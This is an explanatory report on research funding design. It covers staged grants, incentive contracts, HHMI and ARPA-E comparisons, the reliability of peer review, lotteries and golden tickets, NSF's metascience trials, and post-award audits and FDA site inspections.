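A staged award reduces how much money a funder risks before seeing any work. NIH renewals have this effect across several grants, since most American life-science laboratories depend on winning them every three to five years. Venture capitalists do much the same when they make a small first investment and keep the option of stopping.

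Suppose that 30 per cent of projects are good and that each costs $1 million to complete. A funder that pays in full at the start spends $3.33 million for every good project. If it first pays each project $200,000, and reviewers then identify the good ones without error, it can pay the remaining $800,000 only to those, and the cost per good project falls to $1.47 million. The table gives these invented figures for 1,000 projects, excludes the cost of review, and adds two cases in which reviewers make mistakes.

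| Arrangement | Total spending | Good projects completed | Cost per good project |
|---|---|---|---|
| One payment | $1,000 million | 300 | $3.33 million |
| Two stages, perfect review | $440 million | 300 | $1.47 million |
| Review stops a quarter of good projects | $380 million | 225 | $1.69 million |
| Review also passes a fifth of bad projects | $492 million | 225 | $2.19 million |

Staging can save money even when the review makes many errors. If the review caught every bad project, it could stop almost three-quarters of the good ones before the cost per good project reached $3.33 million. The funder could use the savings to start more projects if it had more applicants of the same quality.

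The calculation treats all good projects as equally valuable, but the ones that look bad early may be the most original. In the third row, the review stops 75 good projects. If each of these were worth more than about five times as much as each of the other good projects, paying everyone in full would buy more value per dollar, despite the money wasted on 700 bad projects.

A panel of specialists reviewing Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman's research on messenger RNA, the molecule that carries instructions for making proteins, might well have stopped it after two years. Bjerke and colleagues recount that most molecular biologists thought the molecule impractical for vaccines because it broke down so quickly. Karikó and Weissman, working with limited funding, spent seven years finding a way to inject it without provoking a harmful immune response. Their work later contributed to the Covid-19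 vaccines.

A review can also change what scientists do. Azoulay and Li warn that a renewal policy based on counting publications may lead scientists to finish weak projects just to get a paper, or to search their data until they find something publishable. In Gustavo Manso's 2011 model, which Carnehl and colleagues summarise, a researcher chooses between a safe project and a risky one that will probably fail. If the funder rewards early success generously, she chooses the safe project. To get her to choose the risky one, the funder has to tolerate early failure and reward long-run success.

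Unlimited tolerance of failure would let researchers idle undetected, because idleness and bad luck can look the same for years. In a model by Brett Green and Curtis Taylor, the funder sets a deadline and pays more for earlier success. The extra payment compensates the researcher for the money she could have kept enjoying by pretending to be unlucky. When the project has an intermediate step that the funder can't verify, the funder sets a soft deadline for that step and a hard deadline for the whole project.

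Sofia Moroni studied how to reward a researcher who grows more pessimistic as her work fails to produce a result. The best reward stays constant until the deadline rather than rising to keep her going, because she would put off work if she expected a larger reward later. Ordinary grants rarely pay for results in this way, but Carnehl and colleagues suggest that funders could approximate such a reward by making access to future grants depend on past performance.

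### When ability and effort are both hidden

The deadline models above mostly assume that the funder knows what kind of researcher it has hired. *Funding the Real Deal* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues) drops that assumption. The funder wants a breakthrough, which arrives at random but tends to come sooner if the agent works. The funder cannot see how hard the agent works or how much the work costs, so it offers a menu of contracts and lets each agent choose.

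If only a low-cost laboratory is worth hiring, the funder offers it a reward that declines steadily until a deadline. It pays a high-cost laboratory a lump sum to leave at once, since that laboratory would otherwise sign the same contract and collect the funding. If both are worth hiring, the high-cost laboratory gets the steadily declining reward, and the low-cost laboratory gets a version that also drops suddenly once before the deadline. The funder must know what the breakthrough is worth and recognise it when it arrives, so this approach might suit developing a battery with a target capacity better than studying how kidneys age. Most legislatures would probably also be reluctant to fund payments for laboratories to leave.

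Ridley and colleagues studied how to fund drugs for diseases that mainly affect poor countries when a firm knows its chance of success better than the funder does. They compared payment in advance, payment for success and, more unusually, payment only if the drug fails.

Suppose a trial costs $100 million and a successful drug earns $180 million, ignoring the delay before payment. A firm with an even chance of success expects to lose $10 million, so it won't run the trial. If the funder promises $40 million after a failure, the firm expects to gain $10 million, so it runs the trial. If the firm could instead run a careless trial for $50 million that was certain to fail, it would lose $10 million even after collecting the payment, so it would still choose the careful trial. The careless trial would be more profitable only if the failure payment exceeded $80 million.

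The funder could give this firm the same help with an advance grant of $20 million. But a firm with a 90 per cent chance of success would run the trial anyway, so the funder would gain nothing by giving it $20 million. The failure payment to that firm would cost the funder only $4 million on average.

Using estimates of actual costs and markets, Ridley and colleagues recommend failure payments for tuberculosis drugs if testing costs less than $1 billion. For malaria, where commercial prospects are weaker, they recommend a reward of about $2 billion for success, with some money in advance. Failure payments work because the firm still wants the profit from a successful drug. In basic research, the scientist's desire for credit would have to replace that profit as the incentive, and a funder can't easily tell how strong that desire is.

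### The Howard Hughes comparison

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a nonprofit funder of biomedical research, offers a test of Manso's argument about early failure. It appoints investigators for an initial five years and gives them freedom to change direction. Azoulay and Li describe the first renewal as rather lax and focused mostly on whether the scientists have used that freedom. NIH grantees face shorter review cycles, defined deliverables and less forgiveness of failure.

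In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) compared HHMI investigators with similarly accomplished NIH-funded scientists. They used observed characteristics to estimate each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment, then gave more weight to NIH scientists who resembled the appointees (propensity-score weighting). They then compared how each group's output changed over time (difference-in-differences), which removes any constant gap between the groups.

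The HHMI investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate and moved into new lines of research. According to Azoulay and Li, they also produced more "duds", papers with few or no citations. Risk-taking should increase both, whereas if HHMI had merely picked better scientists, one might expect more highly cited papers and fewer duds. Azoulay told MIT News that the practical lesson is that a researcher must believe the funder will not punish short-term failure.

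HHMI's selectors may have noticed something that publication records did not show, such as a promising experiment under way, so some investigators might have outperformed their matches even without the appointment. HHMI also gives its investigators money and prestige, and the prestige may itself attract citations, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of lenient renewal.

The investigators were also exceptional scientists, and the same terms might do less for others. Carnehl and colleagues cite a survey of American professors by Kyle Myers and Wei Yang Tham, which found that longer grants encouraged riskier projects only among those with long-term job security. A postdoctoral researcher whose contract ends in two years can't wait until the fifth year of a grant for results.

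### Programme directors with discretion

Unlike HHMI, which tolerates early disappointment, the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E) accepts doubtful ideas at the start and then watches them closely. It follows the model of DARPA, the American defence research agency, and gives individual programme directors wide discretion. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) explains that directors serve renewable three-year terms, can recommend projects without strictly following reviewers' scores, and must recommend ending those that fall short.

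Goldstein and Kearney used the agency's internal data to compare the directors' choices with those traditional peer review would have made. The directors tended to fund proposals on which experts disagreed more, and appeared to prefer ones that reviewers called creative. An earlier version of the analysis, *Uncertainty and individual discretion in allocating research funds*, found that the directors favored disputed proposals especially when at least one reviewer thought highly of the idea. Many of these proposals would rank low if judged by their average score.

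Goldstein and Kearney found no significant loss in the projects' short-term performance, but technologies that might transform energy take longer to show results. The directors also managed the projects they chose, so good supervision may have rescued some doubtful choices. In a separate 2020 study, which Azoulay and Li describe, Goldstein and Kearney found that ARPA-E staff often changed projects after the award, particularly their timelines, and reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance.

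Discretion worked less well in an NIH fellowship for postdoctoral researchers, according to a study by Donna Ginther and Misty Heggeness that Azoulay and Li cite. Applicants whom officials funded despite scores below the cutoff later won less research funding than those they passed over despite better scores. Later grants are a narrow measure of a career, and these officials had no projects to manage, but the result suggests that freedom to overrule reviewers is not enough by itself.

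Discretion also works best when the funder knows what it needs. DARPA's parent department will buy many of the technologies the agency develops, so DARPA's staff have a good idea of what would be useful. ARPA-E, by contrast, has to find buyers in the energy market, so it supplements its directors' programmes with an open call every three years. ExecutiveGov reports that these calls bring in ideas from areas the agency had not known about.

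Randomised trials could separate the effects that these comparisons mix together. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes that NIH and the National Science Foundation set up units authorised to run such trials, for example to compare fast grants with grants on the standard timetable. The United Kingdom established a Metascience Unit in 2024. To test the explanation for the HHMI result, a funder could give scientists of similar standing the same amount of money for the same period and randomly choose which of them face a lenient first renewal.

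## Selecting projects by peer review, and by lot

NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF) ask scientists in the applicant's field to judge most proposals before awarding grants. This peer review is the agencies' main defence against adverse selection, but it takes up a great deal of applicants' time, and the result depends partly on who reviews the proposal. Some funders have responded by drawing lots among good proposals, or by letting one enthusiastic reviewer overrule a panel.

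### How NIH and NSF review a proposal

NIH staff check that an application is complete and send it to a review panel called a study section, where the official in charge usually assigns three members to read it closely. They score it from 1 (best) to 9 on the importance of the research and on its rigour and feasibility, and say whether the team has the expertise and resources it needs. The panel normally discusses only about half of its applications, those with the better initial scores. Each member without a conflict of interest then scores the application's overall impact, and NIH averages these scores and multiplies the result by ten. For many grants, NIH also calculates a percentile, which ranks the application against others that the same study section has recently reviewed.

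After the advisory council's review, many NIH institutes used to fund nearly every application up to a set percentile, called a payline. In November 2025 NIH announced that its institutes would stop relying on paylines and would weigh scores together with scientific priorities, career stage and the spread of money across the country. Applicants wait a long time for the result. For example, applications for NIH's Transformative Research Award are due on 3 September 2026, go to scientific review in March 2027 and to the council in May, and the earliest projects start in July (NIH 2026).

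NSF gives more power to a single official, the program officer, who is usually a scientist. The program officer returns proposals that break the rules and sends the others to outside reviewers, who rate them from poor to excellent on intellectual merit and "broader impacts", meaning benefits to society. The reviewers may write separately, meet as a panel, or both. The program officer then considers both their advice and the balance of the whole portfolio, and recommends whether to fund each proposal.

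In December 2025 NSF cut the minimum number of outside reviews from three to two and made panels optional, according to *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report* from COSSA, an association that represents social scientists. *Washington Update*, from the federation of biology societies FASEB, links the changes in NSF's biology directorate partly to staff cuts, and reports that the directorate now uses panels for proposals whose scores vary. The University of Utah's *Changes to NSF peer review process* gives NSF's own reasoning, which is that program officers generally know enough to make a recommendation without the usual three or more reviews. The agency can supervise its own employees more easily than outside reviewers, but an employee who handles a broad field will know less about many of the projects. Since August 2025 a presidential order has also required political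 appointees to review awards.

According to NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request*, the agency evaluated 43,532 proposals in fiscal year 2025, obtained 197,242 reviews and made 8,377 competitive awards. That is about 4.5 reviews per proposal and a success rate of 19 per cent. AIMBE (2026), which represents medical and biological engineers, says awards fell 21 per cent from the previous year. NIH funded roughly one research project application in five in 2023. APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026) reported that by April 2026 NIH had made about 10,000 awards for the year, compared with around 18,000 by that point in earlier years. Award counts alone don't give a success rate, but the rate could have held steady only if applications had also fallen sharply.

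### Reviewers have interests of their own

An official who cannot tell a sound kidney study from a weak one can ask three kidney specialists. She is then delegating again, to reviewers who may compete with the applicant or want more money for their own field. They also have little to gain from reading carefully, because the agency cannot easily tell a thoughtful review from a hasty one.

NIH has already dealt with one form of this problem. When a funder compares raw scores across fields, each panel can attract money to its field by scoring generously, as Adda and Ottaviani explain in *Grantmaking, Grading on a Curve, and the Paradox of Relative Evaluation*. NIH officials called the result "score creep". In 1988 NIH began converting scores to percentiles within each study section, so a panel that gave everyone excellent marks no longer helped its field.

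Agencies also bar reviewers from judging close colleagues, but the people with the strongest interest in a proposal often know the most about it. Danielle Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) found that NIH reviewers were better at judging projects related to their own work but also more biased towards them. The benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias, so an agency that allowed only reviewers with no stake in the field might choose worse projects.

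### How noisy review changes who applies

Scientists decide whether to apply partly by guessing how reviewers will judge them. In Adda and Ottaviani's model, each researcher knows her project's merit, *θ*. Applying costs her *c*, mainly in time, and a grant brings her a private benefit *v*. Reviewers see a noisy signal of merit, *x*, and fund every application whose signal reaches a standard *x̂*. She applies if

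*v* × Pr(*x* ≥ *x̂* | *θ*) ≥ *c*.

She applies only if her chance of winning is at least *c*/*v*. Better projects have better chances, so researchers apply if and only if their projects are above some level of merit.

Suppose a field has ten grants, an application takes 100 hours, and a grant is worth 500 hours to the researcher who wins it. A researcher will then apply only if her chance of winning is at least 20 per cent. If reviewers could see merit perfectly, only the ten strongest researchers would apply, and they would all win. If reviewers chose at random, 50 would apply, each with a one in five chance. Between these extremes, noisier review brings in more applicants, because it shifts some of the chance of winning from the strongest researchers to weaker ones, who then find it worth applying.

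The effect is larger when a funder divides its budget among fields according to demand. Under proportional apportionment, field *i* receives

*B*ᵢ = *B* × *a*ᵢ / (*a*₁ + … + *a*ₙ),

where *B* is the total budget and *a*ᵢ the number of applications in the field. Every field then has the same success rate. A field with noisy review attracts more applications, which bring it more money, which in turn attracts still more applications. Fields whose reviewers agree with one another lose out.

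Adda and Ottaviani call the extreme case the paradox of relative evaluation. Suppose 1,000 researchers know exactly how they rank, reviewers make no errors, and the funder always supports 20 per cent of applicants. Only the top 200 have a reason to apply. But if only 200 apply, the funder will support 40, so those ranked 41 to 200 stay out too. By the same reasoning, all but the top eight then drop out, and eventually nobody applies. A funder can avoid this by fixing each field's budget, as Adda and Ottaviani say NSF does.

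They tested the model on a change at the European Research Council (ERC), which funds researchers in every discipline. Until 2014 the ERC gave about 39 per cent of its money to life sciences, 44 per cent to physical sciences and engineering, and 17 per cent to social sciences and humanities. Panels within each domain shared that domain's money in proportion to applications. The ERC then began dividing its whole budget among all 25 panels in proportion to applications. Funding for social sciences and humanities rose by 60 per cent, and funding for life sciences fell by 20 per cent.

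To test whether noise explained these changes, Adda and Ottaviani measured how much reviewers disagreed in each field. The ERC's scores were not available, so they used 40,156 grades that reviewers had given to 9,964 applications at the Research Council of Norway. Software matched each application to an ERC panel by its title and abstract. Reviewers agreed most in mathematics and astronomy and least in history and cultural studies. The reform changed which panels competed with each other, and therefore whether a panel's review was noisier than its competitors'. A panel whose noise was one standard deviation higher had 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations more applications. Its share of the budget rose by about half a percentage point, from a typical 4 per cent.

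The panels showed no such trend before the reform. But fields with noisy review differ from others in many ways. For example, historians may have fewer other places to apply than molecular biologists, so they may have responded more strongly to the new money whatever they thought of the reviewers.

In the model, a field's representatives also have a reason to tolerate bad reviewing, since more noise can bring the field a larger budget. As one remedy, Adda and Ottaviani consider putting a noisy field and a more consensual one before the same panel. The accurate scores in the consensual field spread out more, so its best applicants take most of the top places. This shifts the advantage to the consensual field, and researchers in noisier fields, such as historians, may object.

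### How much effort goes into proposals

Adda and Ottaviani assume that every application in a field takes the same amount of work. In *Contest Models Highlight Inherent Inefficiencies of Scientific Funding Competitions*, Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom (2019) let researchers choose how much work to put into a proposal. They treat funding as a contest in which every entrant does this work but only some win. A researcher with a good project can write a strong proposal with less work than one with a poor project, and the funder supports the strongest proposals. Some of the work improves the research, but much of it serves only to outrank rivals.

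Gross and Bergstrom found that when a funder can support only a few proposals, the effort researchers waste on applying may be comparable to the scientific value of all the work the funder supports. If researchers also want grants for promotion or prestige, they work even harder on proposals, and a programme with few awards can leave science worse off than no programme.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose projects range evenly in value from 0 to 100, researchers measure effort in the same units, and the funder supports the best tenth of proposals. The researcher who just misses out has a project worth almost 90, so she would spend up to 90 units of effort to take a winner's place. Each winner must therefore spend 90 to keep her out. The average winning project is worth 95, so society gains a net 5 from each award.

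Now suppose the funder enters the best half of the proposals in a lottery that funds one in five of them. The weakest project to qualify is worth 50 and has a 20 per cent chance of funding, so its researcher will spend at most 10. The five qualifiers for each award together spend 50, the average winner is worth 75, and society gains 25. The lottery funds weaker projects than the contest, but saves more effort than it loses in quality. This result depends on project values being evenly spread. If a few projects are worth far more than the rest, the contest can do better because it picks those projects and the lottery usually misses them.

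Real waste appears to be well below the level in this illustration. Adda and Ottaviani cite a survey of astronomers and psychologists who had applied to American agencies, in which lead investigators spent an average of 116 hours on each proposal. At NSF's 2025 success rate, that would be about 600 hours per award, or 15 working weeks. This is a lot of time, but less than the time spent on a project that employs several people for years. The survey figure leaves out the time of colleagues, university staff and reviewers, and any experiments that scientists ran mainly to impress reviewers.

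Gross and Bergstrom suggest two remedies: partial lotteries and funding researchers for past success. Adda and Ottaviani's model suggests a problem with lotteries. They make selection noisier, so each applicant may write less while more people apply. Whether this saves time overall depends on which effect is larger, and a funder with too few reviewers might notice the extra proposals before the hours applicants saved.

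### Do reviewers agree?

Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, reviews studies of how reliably panels choose projects. In one, Graves and colleagues (2011) examined 2,705 applications to an Australian funder, 620 of which had been funded. They repeatedly resampled the panel members' scores to simulate different panels, and recalculated which applications would win. They found that 59 per cent of the 620 winners sometimes lost, and that only 9 per cent of all applications won every time.

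Mayo and colleagues (2006) asked what would happen if only two reviewers scored each proposal. Depending on the pair, the proposal that the full panel ranked first would have missed the cutoff between 9 and 35 per cent of the time. Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to NIH and found essentially no agreement among them. NIH had eventually funded all 25, however, so the reviewers were comparing good applications with one another. They might have agreed more if the sample had included bad ones.

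Having reviewers meet to discuss proposals does not reliably solve the problem. Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) randomly formed two panels and gave both the same 65 proposals. The panels' scores after discussion agreed no better than the averages of their members' scores had before it. In an experiment with NIH-style panels, discussion brought members of the same panel closer together but moved different panels further apart. According to another study that Wang cites, discussion moves about one application in ten across the funding line, more often below it than above it.

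Adding reviewers helps up to a point. Sorrell and colleagues (2018) studied 1,561 outside reviews of 280 applications and found that the average score predicted a funding board's decision much better than any single score, with no material gain beyond four reviewers. NSF's new minimum is two reviewers, although its average in 2025 was above four. The study measured only how well reviewers predicted the board's decisions, which could themselves be wrong.

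### Do scores predict good research?

Reviewers could disagree about individual proposals and still pick out better research on average. In *Big Names or Big Ideas* (2015), Danielle Li and Leila Agha examined more than 130,000 R01 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. A review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations and 7 per cent fewer publications. The relationship remained after they accounted for the investigator's publications, earlier grants and institution, so the scores reflected more than the investigator's reputation.

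Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data in *NIH Peer Review Percentile Scores Are Poorly Predictive of Grant Productivity*. They kept only the 102,740 grants that scored in the top 20 per cent, because most competition now takes place in that range. Within that group, scores predicted productivity poorly. Both results can be right, because reviewers may be able to tell an excellent proposal from a mediocre one without being able to rank two excellent ones.

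Other studies have also found mixed results. Lauer and colleagues (2015) examined 6,873 grants over thirty years at the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of NIH. When they compared a random grant that had produced a paper in the most-cited tenth with one that had not, reviewers had scored the first as better only 52 per cent of the time. Gallo and colleagues (2014) found a moderate correlation between scores and citations for 227 grants from a biology funder. Guthrie and colleagues (2018) reviewed 105 studies and concluded that grant review is at best a weak predictor of performance, and that its best-documented effect is a bias against innovative work.

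These studies compare only projects that received money. The biology funder, for instance, turned down 1,836 other applications, and nobody knows what those applicants would have achieved with its support. Lindner and Nakamura (2015) argue that a correlation between scores and results among funded grants is therefore not a valid test of whether scores predict success.

A correlation measured among winners can greatly understate how well review scores predict merit across all applicants. Suppose that scores and true merit both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and have a correlation of 0.3 across all applicants. If the funder supports the top 10 per cent by score, the correlation among the winners will be about 0.13, because their scores are so close together. A researcher who studied only the winners might conclude that review was almost worthless.

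It would be worth a good deal. The top tenth of scores average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying by 0.3 gives the expected merit of those projects, about 0.53 standard deviations above the mean. The table compares this with other ways to fund 10 per cent of applicants.

| How the funder chooses | Average merit if the correlation is 0.3 | Average merit if scores are perfect |
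|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 0.53 | 1.75 |
| Top 5 per cent, then a draw for half of the next 10 per cent | 0.50 | 1.68 |
| A draw for one in three of the top 30 per cent | 0.35 | 1.16 |
| A draw among everyone | 0 | 0 |

Choosing projects by imperfect review scores misses most of the possible gain from selection, but a lottery among all applicants misses all of it. A lottery limited to proposals near the funding line loses very little compared with funding strictly by score.

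The heart institute used extra money from the 2009 Recovery Act to fund 165 R01 proposals that it would otherwise have rejected. Danthi and colleagues (2015) compared these grants with 458 that had met the usual standard and found no clear difference in citation impact per dollar. The extra grants were shorter and smaller, so the comparison is not exact, but the result fits the view that reviewers cannot rank proposals finely near the cutoff.

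### Drawing lots

In a partial lottery, reviewers first remove proposals they consider unsound. The funder may support the very best outright, then draws at random among the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council uses a random draw for one of its schemes, after reviewers have checked that each proposal is suitable. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany used a draw in its Experiment! programme, and the British Academy has used one for small grants since 2022. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only when it cannot separate proposals near the funding line. Heyard and colleagues (2022) reanalysed its scores with a statistical model and argued that rankings there were too uncertain to justify a sharp cutoff.

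Among proposals that reach the draw, a lottery stops reviewers from using small differences in score to favour friends or familiar ideas. But reviewers still decide which proposals reach the draw, and they may reject unusual ones. A funder that wants more unconventional work therefore needs a lenient first screen, which, as the table shows, may lower average quality more than a draw confined to proposals near the funding line.

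Most of the results so far concern whether scientists will accept lotteries. Liu and colleagues (2020) surveyed applicants to the New Zealand scheme and found that they favoured random allocation by about two to one. These applicants had chosen to enter a lottery, so they were perhaps unusually tolerant of one. Axel Philipps (2022) surveyed scientists more broadly and found that they generally rejected pure chance but accepted a draw after peer review. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has proposed that NSF try lotteries on good proposals it has turned down, and cites mostly positive feedback from New Zealand, Germany and Switzerland.

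None of this shows whether lottery winners do better research than the people reviewers would have chosen. But a lottery makes it easier to measure the effect of the grants themselves. The winners and losers of a draw are alike on average, so a funder can estimate that effect by following both groups. The same comparison is less reliable for ordinary awards, because the winners would probably have done better even without the money.

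### Golden tickets

A golden ticket lets one reviewer advance a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given each reviewer in its Villum Experiment programme one ticket per round since 2017. Supporters argue that averaging scores rejects bold ideas that one expert understands and the others dislike. COSSA's *White House Issues ‘Golden Age of Science’ Report and 2028 Research Priorities* reports that NSF's technology directorate described a version in 2023 and is now piloting it, and that the White House recommended golden tickets in July 2026.

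There would be plenty of proposals to use them on. In four sections of a Swiss funding call, 53 of 239 rejected proposals had at least one reviewer who scored them above the funding line. There is much less evidence on whether these reviewers are right. The published study of the Villum programme relies on interviews and surveys about how grantees see risk.

Wang tested the idea on papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference that publishes reviewers' scores even for the papers it rejects. He took 10,625 rejected papers from 2017 to 2024, leaving out 2020 in the main analysis because the scoring scale was unusual. He then imagined that the conference had extra places equal to 10 per cent of the number it accepted, and compared several ways to fill them:

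- The first rule chose the papers with the highest average score.
- Another chose those with the highest single score.
- To imitate a golden ticket, a third looked for a large gap between the best and second-best scores, after adjusting for the average and the number of reviewers.
- A fourth chose the papers on which reviewers disagreed most in either direction.
- As a benchmark, Wang also calculated what a lottery would achieve.

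He judged each method by how the papers it chose ranked in citations over two years against others submitted in the same year. Papers with the highest averages ranked 7.75 percentile points above those chosen by the imitation golden ticket (95 per cent interval 4.35 to 11.09) and 6.63 points above those chosen by lottery. The imitation ticket did about as well as the lottery, and slightly worse than choosing the papers with the most disagreement.

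Wang also paired papers that had the same average score, year and number of reviewers, but only one paper in each pair had a reviewer who rated it good enough to accept. In the 698 pairs with citation records for both papers, that reviewer's support made almost no difference to citations. This challenges golden tickets more directly, because it tests whether an enthusiastic reviewer knows something that the average score misses.

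A real ticket might still do better than Wang's imitation. His rule deliberately removes the effect of the average score, whereas a reviewer with one ticket would probably use it on a proposal she thought outstanding. Choosing papers by their highest single score beat the lottery by 5.61 points, nearly as much as choosing by the average, but mostly because papers with a very high score also tend to have a good average. A reviewer may also know things her score does not show, and she may think harder when she can use her ticket only once.

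Citations to conference papers are an imperfect guide to grants as well. Reviewers of a proposal must guess whether the work will succeed, because they can't read the finished result as reviewers of a paper can. Researchers can also post a rejected paper online or publish it elsewhere, whereas a rejected proposal may never become research. Citations reward popular topics, and two years is too short to judge some ideas. Wang could find citation records for only 69.8 per cent of the rejected papers. He also compared averages, which can hide the few exceptional successes that supporters of golden tickets mostly hope for.

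### NSF's planned trials

NSF has been preparing to test such methods for several years. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 directed it to consider alternatives to its usual ways of reviewing and funding research. NSF later announced an agreement with the Institute for Progress to design experiments. Its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) includes money for a unit devoted to metascience, the scientific study of how science works. The unit would try golden tickets and explore fast grants alongside longer ones.

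In August 2026 NSF offered more than $1.5 billion through 12 new funding opportunities, many of which will include what it calls structured experiments to test whether changes in proposal design, review methods, award length and speed lead to better and more ambitious research. On 10 September NSF said that a new Office of Metascience would assess its new initiatives, expand those that work and end those that do not. An early pilot by Britain's Metascience Unit sped up grant decisions by three months, according to the Institute for Progress, though speed is much easier to measure than the quality of research.

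NSF has yet to report results from its golden tickets. A useful trial would ask reviewers to name the proposals they wanted to rescue, then fund a random half of them. It would also fund some proposals whose average scores fell just below the cutoff, since the same money could have gone to those. If NSF funded every ticket and counted the successes, it could not tell whether the reviewers had chosen well or whether most researchers do good work when funded.

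The trial would also have to be large. NSF would need about 250 projects in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation in average results. To detect whether golden tickets raised the share of projects producing major breakthroughs from 2 to 4 per cent, it would need more than 1,100 in each group, and it might have to wait a decade to count the breakthroughs.

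## Monitoring spending and work after the award

Once a grant has begun, the funder relies on the university's reports and later audits. The rules for federal grant money are in the Uniform Guidance, Part 200 of Title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which covers universities, charities, and state and local governments. The table lists the main checks in roughly the order a university meets them.

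| Check | What it shows | What it leaves unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Progress report, usually yearly | The scientist's own account of results, papers and changes of plan | Experiments she left out, and whether the data support her claims |
| Cost claims, as the university draws money | How much it has spent, and on which award | What a particular purchase contributed to the research |
| Effort records | Whose salary the university charged to the grant, and for what share of their time | How well they worked |
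| Site visit, mostly for large or risky awards | Staff, equipment, accounting systems and some records | What happens on other days |
| Single audit, for recipients that spend $1 million or more of federal award money in a year | Whether the accounts are fair and the recipient follows the main rules | Most individual grants, and the quality of the science |
| Inspector-general audit, with no fixed spending threshold | Selected transactions in detail, or how well the agency supervised an award | Recipients that the inspector general did not select |
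| Closeout, within 120 days of the grant's end | Final results, spending and inventions | Findings that fail later |

None of these checks routinely compares a published result with the raw data behind it.

### The single audit

Congress created the single audit so that a university with grants from ten agencies would not need ten separate audits. For fiscal years starting on or after 1 October 2024, recipients need a single audit if they spend at least $1 million in federal awards during the year, according to the Federal Audit Clearinghouse's *Is my organization required to conduct a Single Audit*. The threshold was previously $750,000. Recipients below the threshold are generally exempt, but they must still let federal officials see their records on request.

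The university chooses its own auditor. eCFR's *Subpart F—Audit Requirements*, the current federal rules, requires it to consider the results of outside reviews of the auditor's work. If the university recovers more than $1 million a year in overheads, it cannot hire the firm that prepared its overhead claim. An auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. As a partial remedy, each recipient that spends more than $50 million a year in federal awards has a lead agency, which reviews the quality of selected audits.

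The auditor first decides whether the university's financial statements are fair. She then tests its internal controls, such as who must approve a purchase, and checks whether it has followed the most important rules for its larger federal programmes. A university's research grants normally count as a single programme, so she can test a sample of payments without examining most of the grants.

The audit is due 30 days after the university receives the auditor's report or nine months after its fiscal year ends, whichever is earlier. If a laboratory misspends money on the first day of the fiscal year, the funder may not learn of it for 21 months. By then, a five-year grant could be well into its second or third year.

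### Why auditors check receipts more readily than results

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors need something they can check against an agreed standard, so organisations that face audits produce records that meet this need. Auditors then spend much of their time examining an organisation's internal controls, and less on the work those controls cover. Power doubted that this always improved the work, because an organisation may keep its paperwork in a compliance office that has little effect on anyone else, or may change what it does to suit the auditors. People usually call for more auditing when an audit misses a scandal.

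The single audit's main tasks include testing internal controls. An accountant can establish that a centrifuge cost $40,000, that the right person approved it and that the grant allowed equipment, but it takes a specialist to judge whether the experiment needed one.

In January 2023, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services completed an audit of three NIH awards to EcoHealth Alliance, worth about $8.0 million. EcoHealth, a New York nonprofit that studied animal viruses, had passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The auditors identified $89,171 in costs that the rules did not allow, about 1.1 per cent of the total, and recommended that EcoHealth refund that amount.

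The auditors did not judge the experiments themselves, as Power would have expected. But they found that EcoHealth had submitted one progress report almost two years late, that NIH had been slow to pursue it, and that EcoHealth could not obtain scientific records it needed from Wuhan. These procedural failures mattered far more than the $89,171 in unallowable costs because they had kept NIH from supervising potentially dangerous work. Checking procedure can therefore reveal that a funder is failing to supervise research, even when the auditors cannot say whether the science was sound.

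The amounts auditors question are a poor measure of what the government loses. A questioned cost is only an auditor's claim that a charge broke the rules or lacked adequate documentation, and the agency then decides whether to disallow it. In a dispute over research overheads that began around 1990, a government official alleged that Stanford University had overcharged by as much as $200 million. Stanford and the government settled in 1994 for $1.2 million.

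### When the government checks the data

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks research more closely than funders usually do. Under its Bioresearch Monitoring Program, investigators visit the hospitals and clinics that produced the data. The FDA is a regulator, and companies pay for most of the studies it inspects, but it faces a similar problem because a company that wants to sell a drug knows more about its trials than the officials who decide whether to approve the drug.

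The FDA cannot visit every site, so its reviewers pick some of those most likely to affect the decision. They look for sites that enrolled many patients, reported unusually good results or few side effects, or had trouble in earlier inspections. A complaint can also prompt a visit.

At the site, investigators compare the data the company submitted with the source records, such as hospital charts and laboratory reports. If the submission lists a patient as free of blood clots, they can look for the scan. They also check that patients existed, qualified for the trial and gave consent, and that the site can account for the drug it received. At the end, they give the doctor in charge a written list of any serious problems, and she can respond.

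FDA then classifies the inspection as no action, voluntary action or official action. For official action, the most serious class, it can send a public warning letter, exclude the site's data from its decision on the drug, or, after giving the doctor a chance to respond, disqualify her from testing experimental drugs. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges for fraud.

Roughly 2 per cent of the several hundred clinical sites that FDA inspected in fiscal year 2013 received the most serious classification. This rate cannot be applied to all trials. FDA chooses sites partly because they look suspicious, which would raise the rate, but it also favours large sites, which may be better run. The HHS inspector general estimated in 2007 that FDA had inspected only about 1 per cent of trial sites between 2000 and 2005.

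In a 2015 article for *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Charles Seife, a journalism professor at New York University, identified 57 published trials in which FDA inspectors had found significant violations at one or more sites. In 22 of them, the problems included false information. Only 3 of the 78 papers from these trials mentioned what the inspectors had found. In one trial of the blood thinner rivaroxaban, inspectors found serious problems at 8 of the 16 sites they visited. FDA decided that the whole study was unreliable, but the published paper did not mention this.

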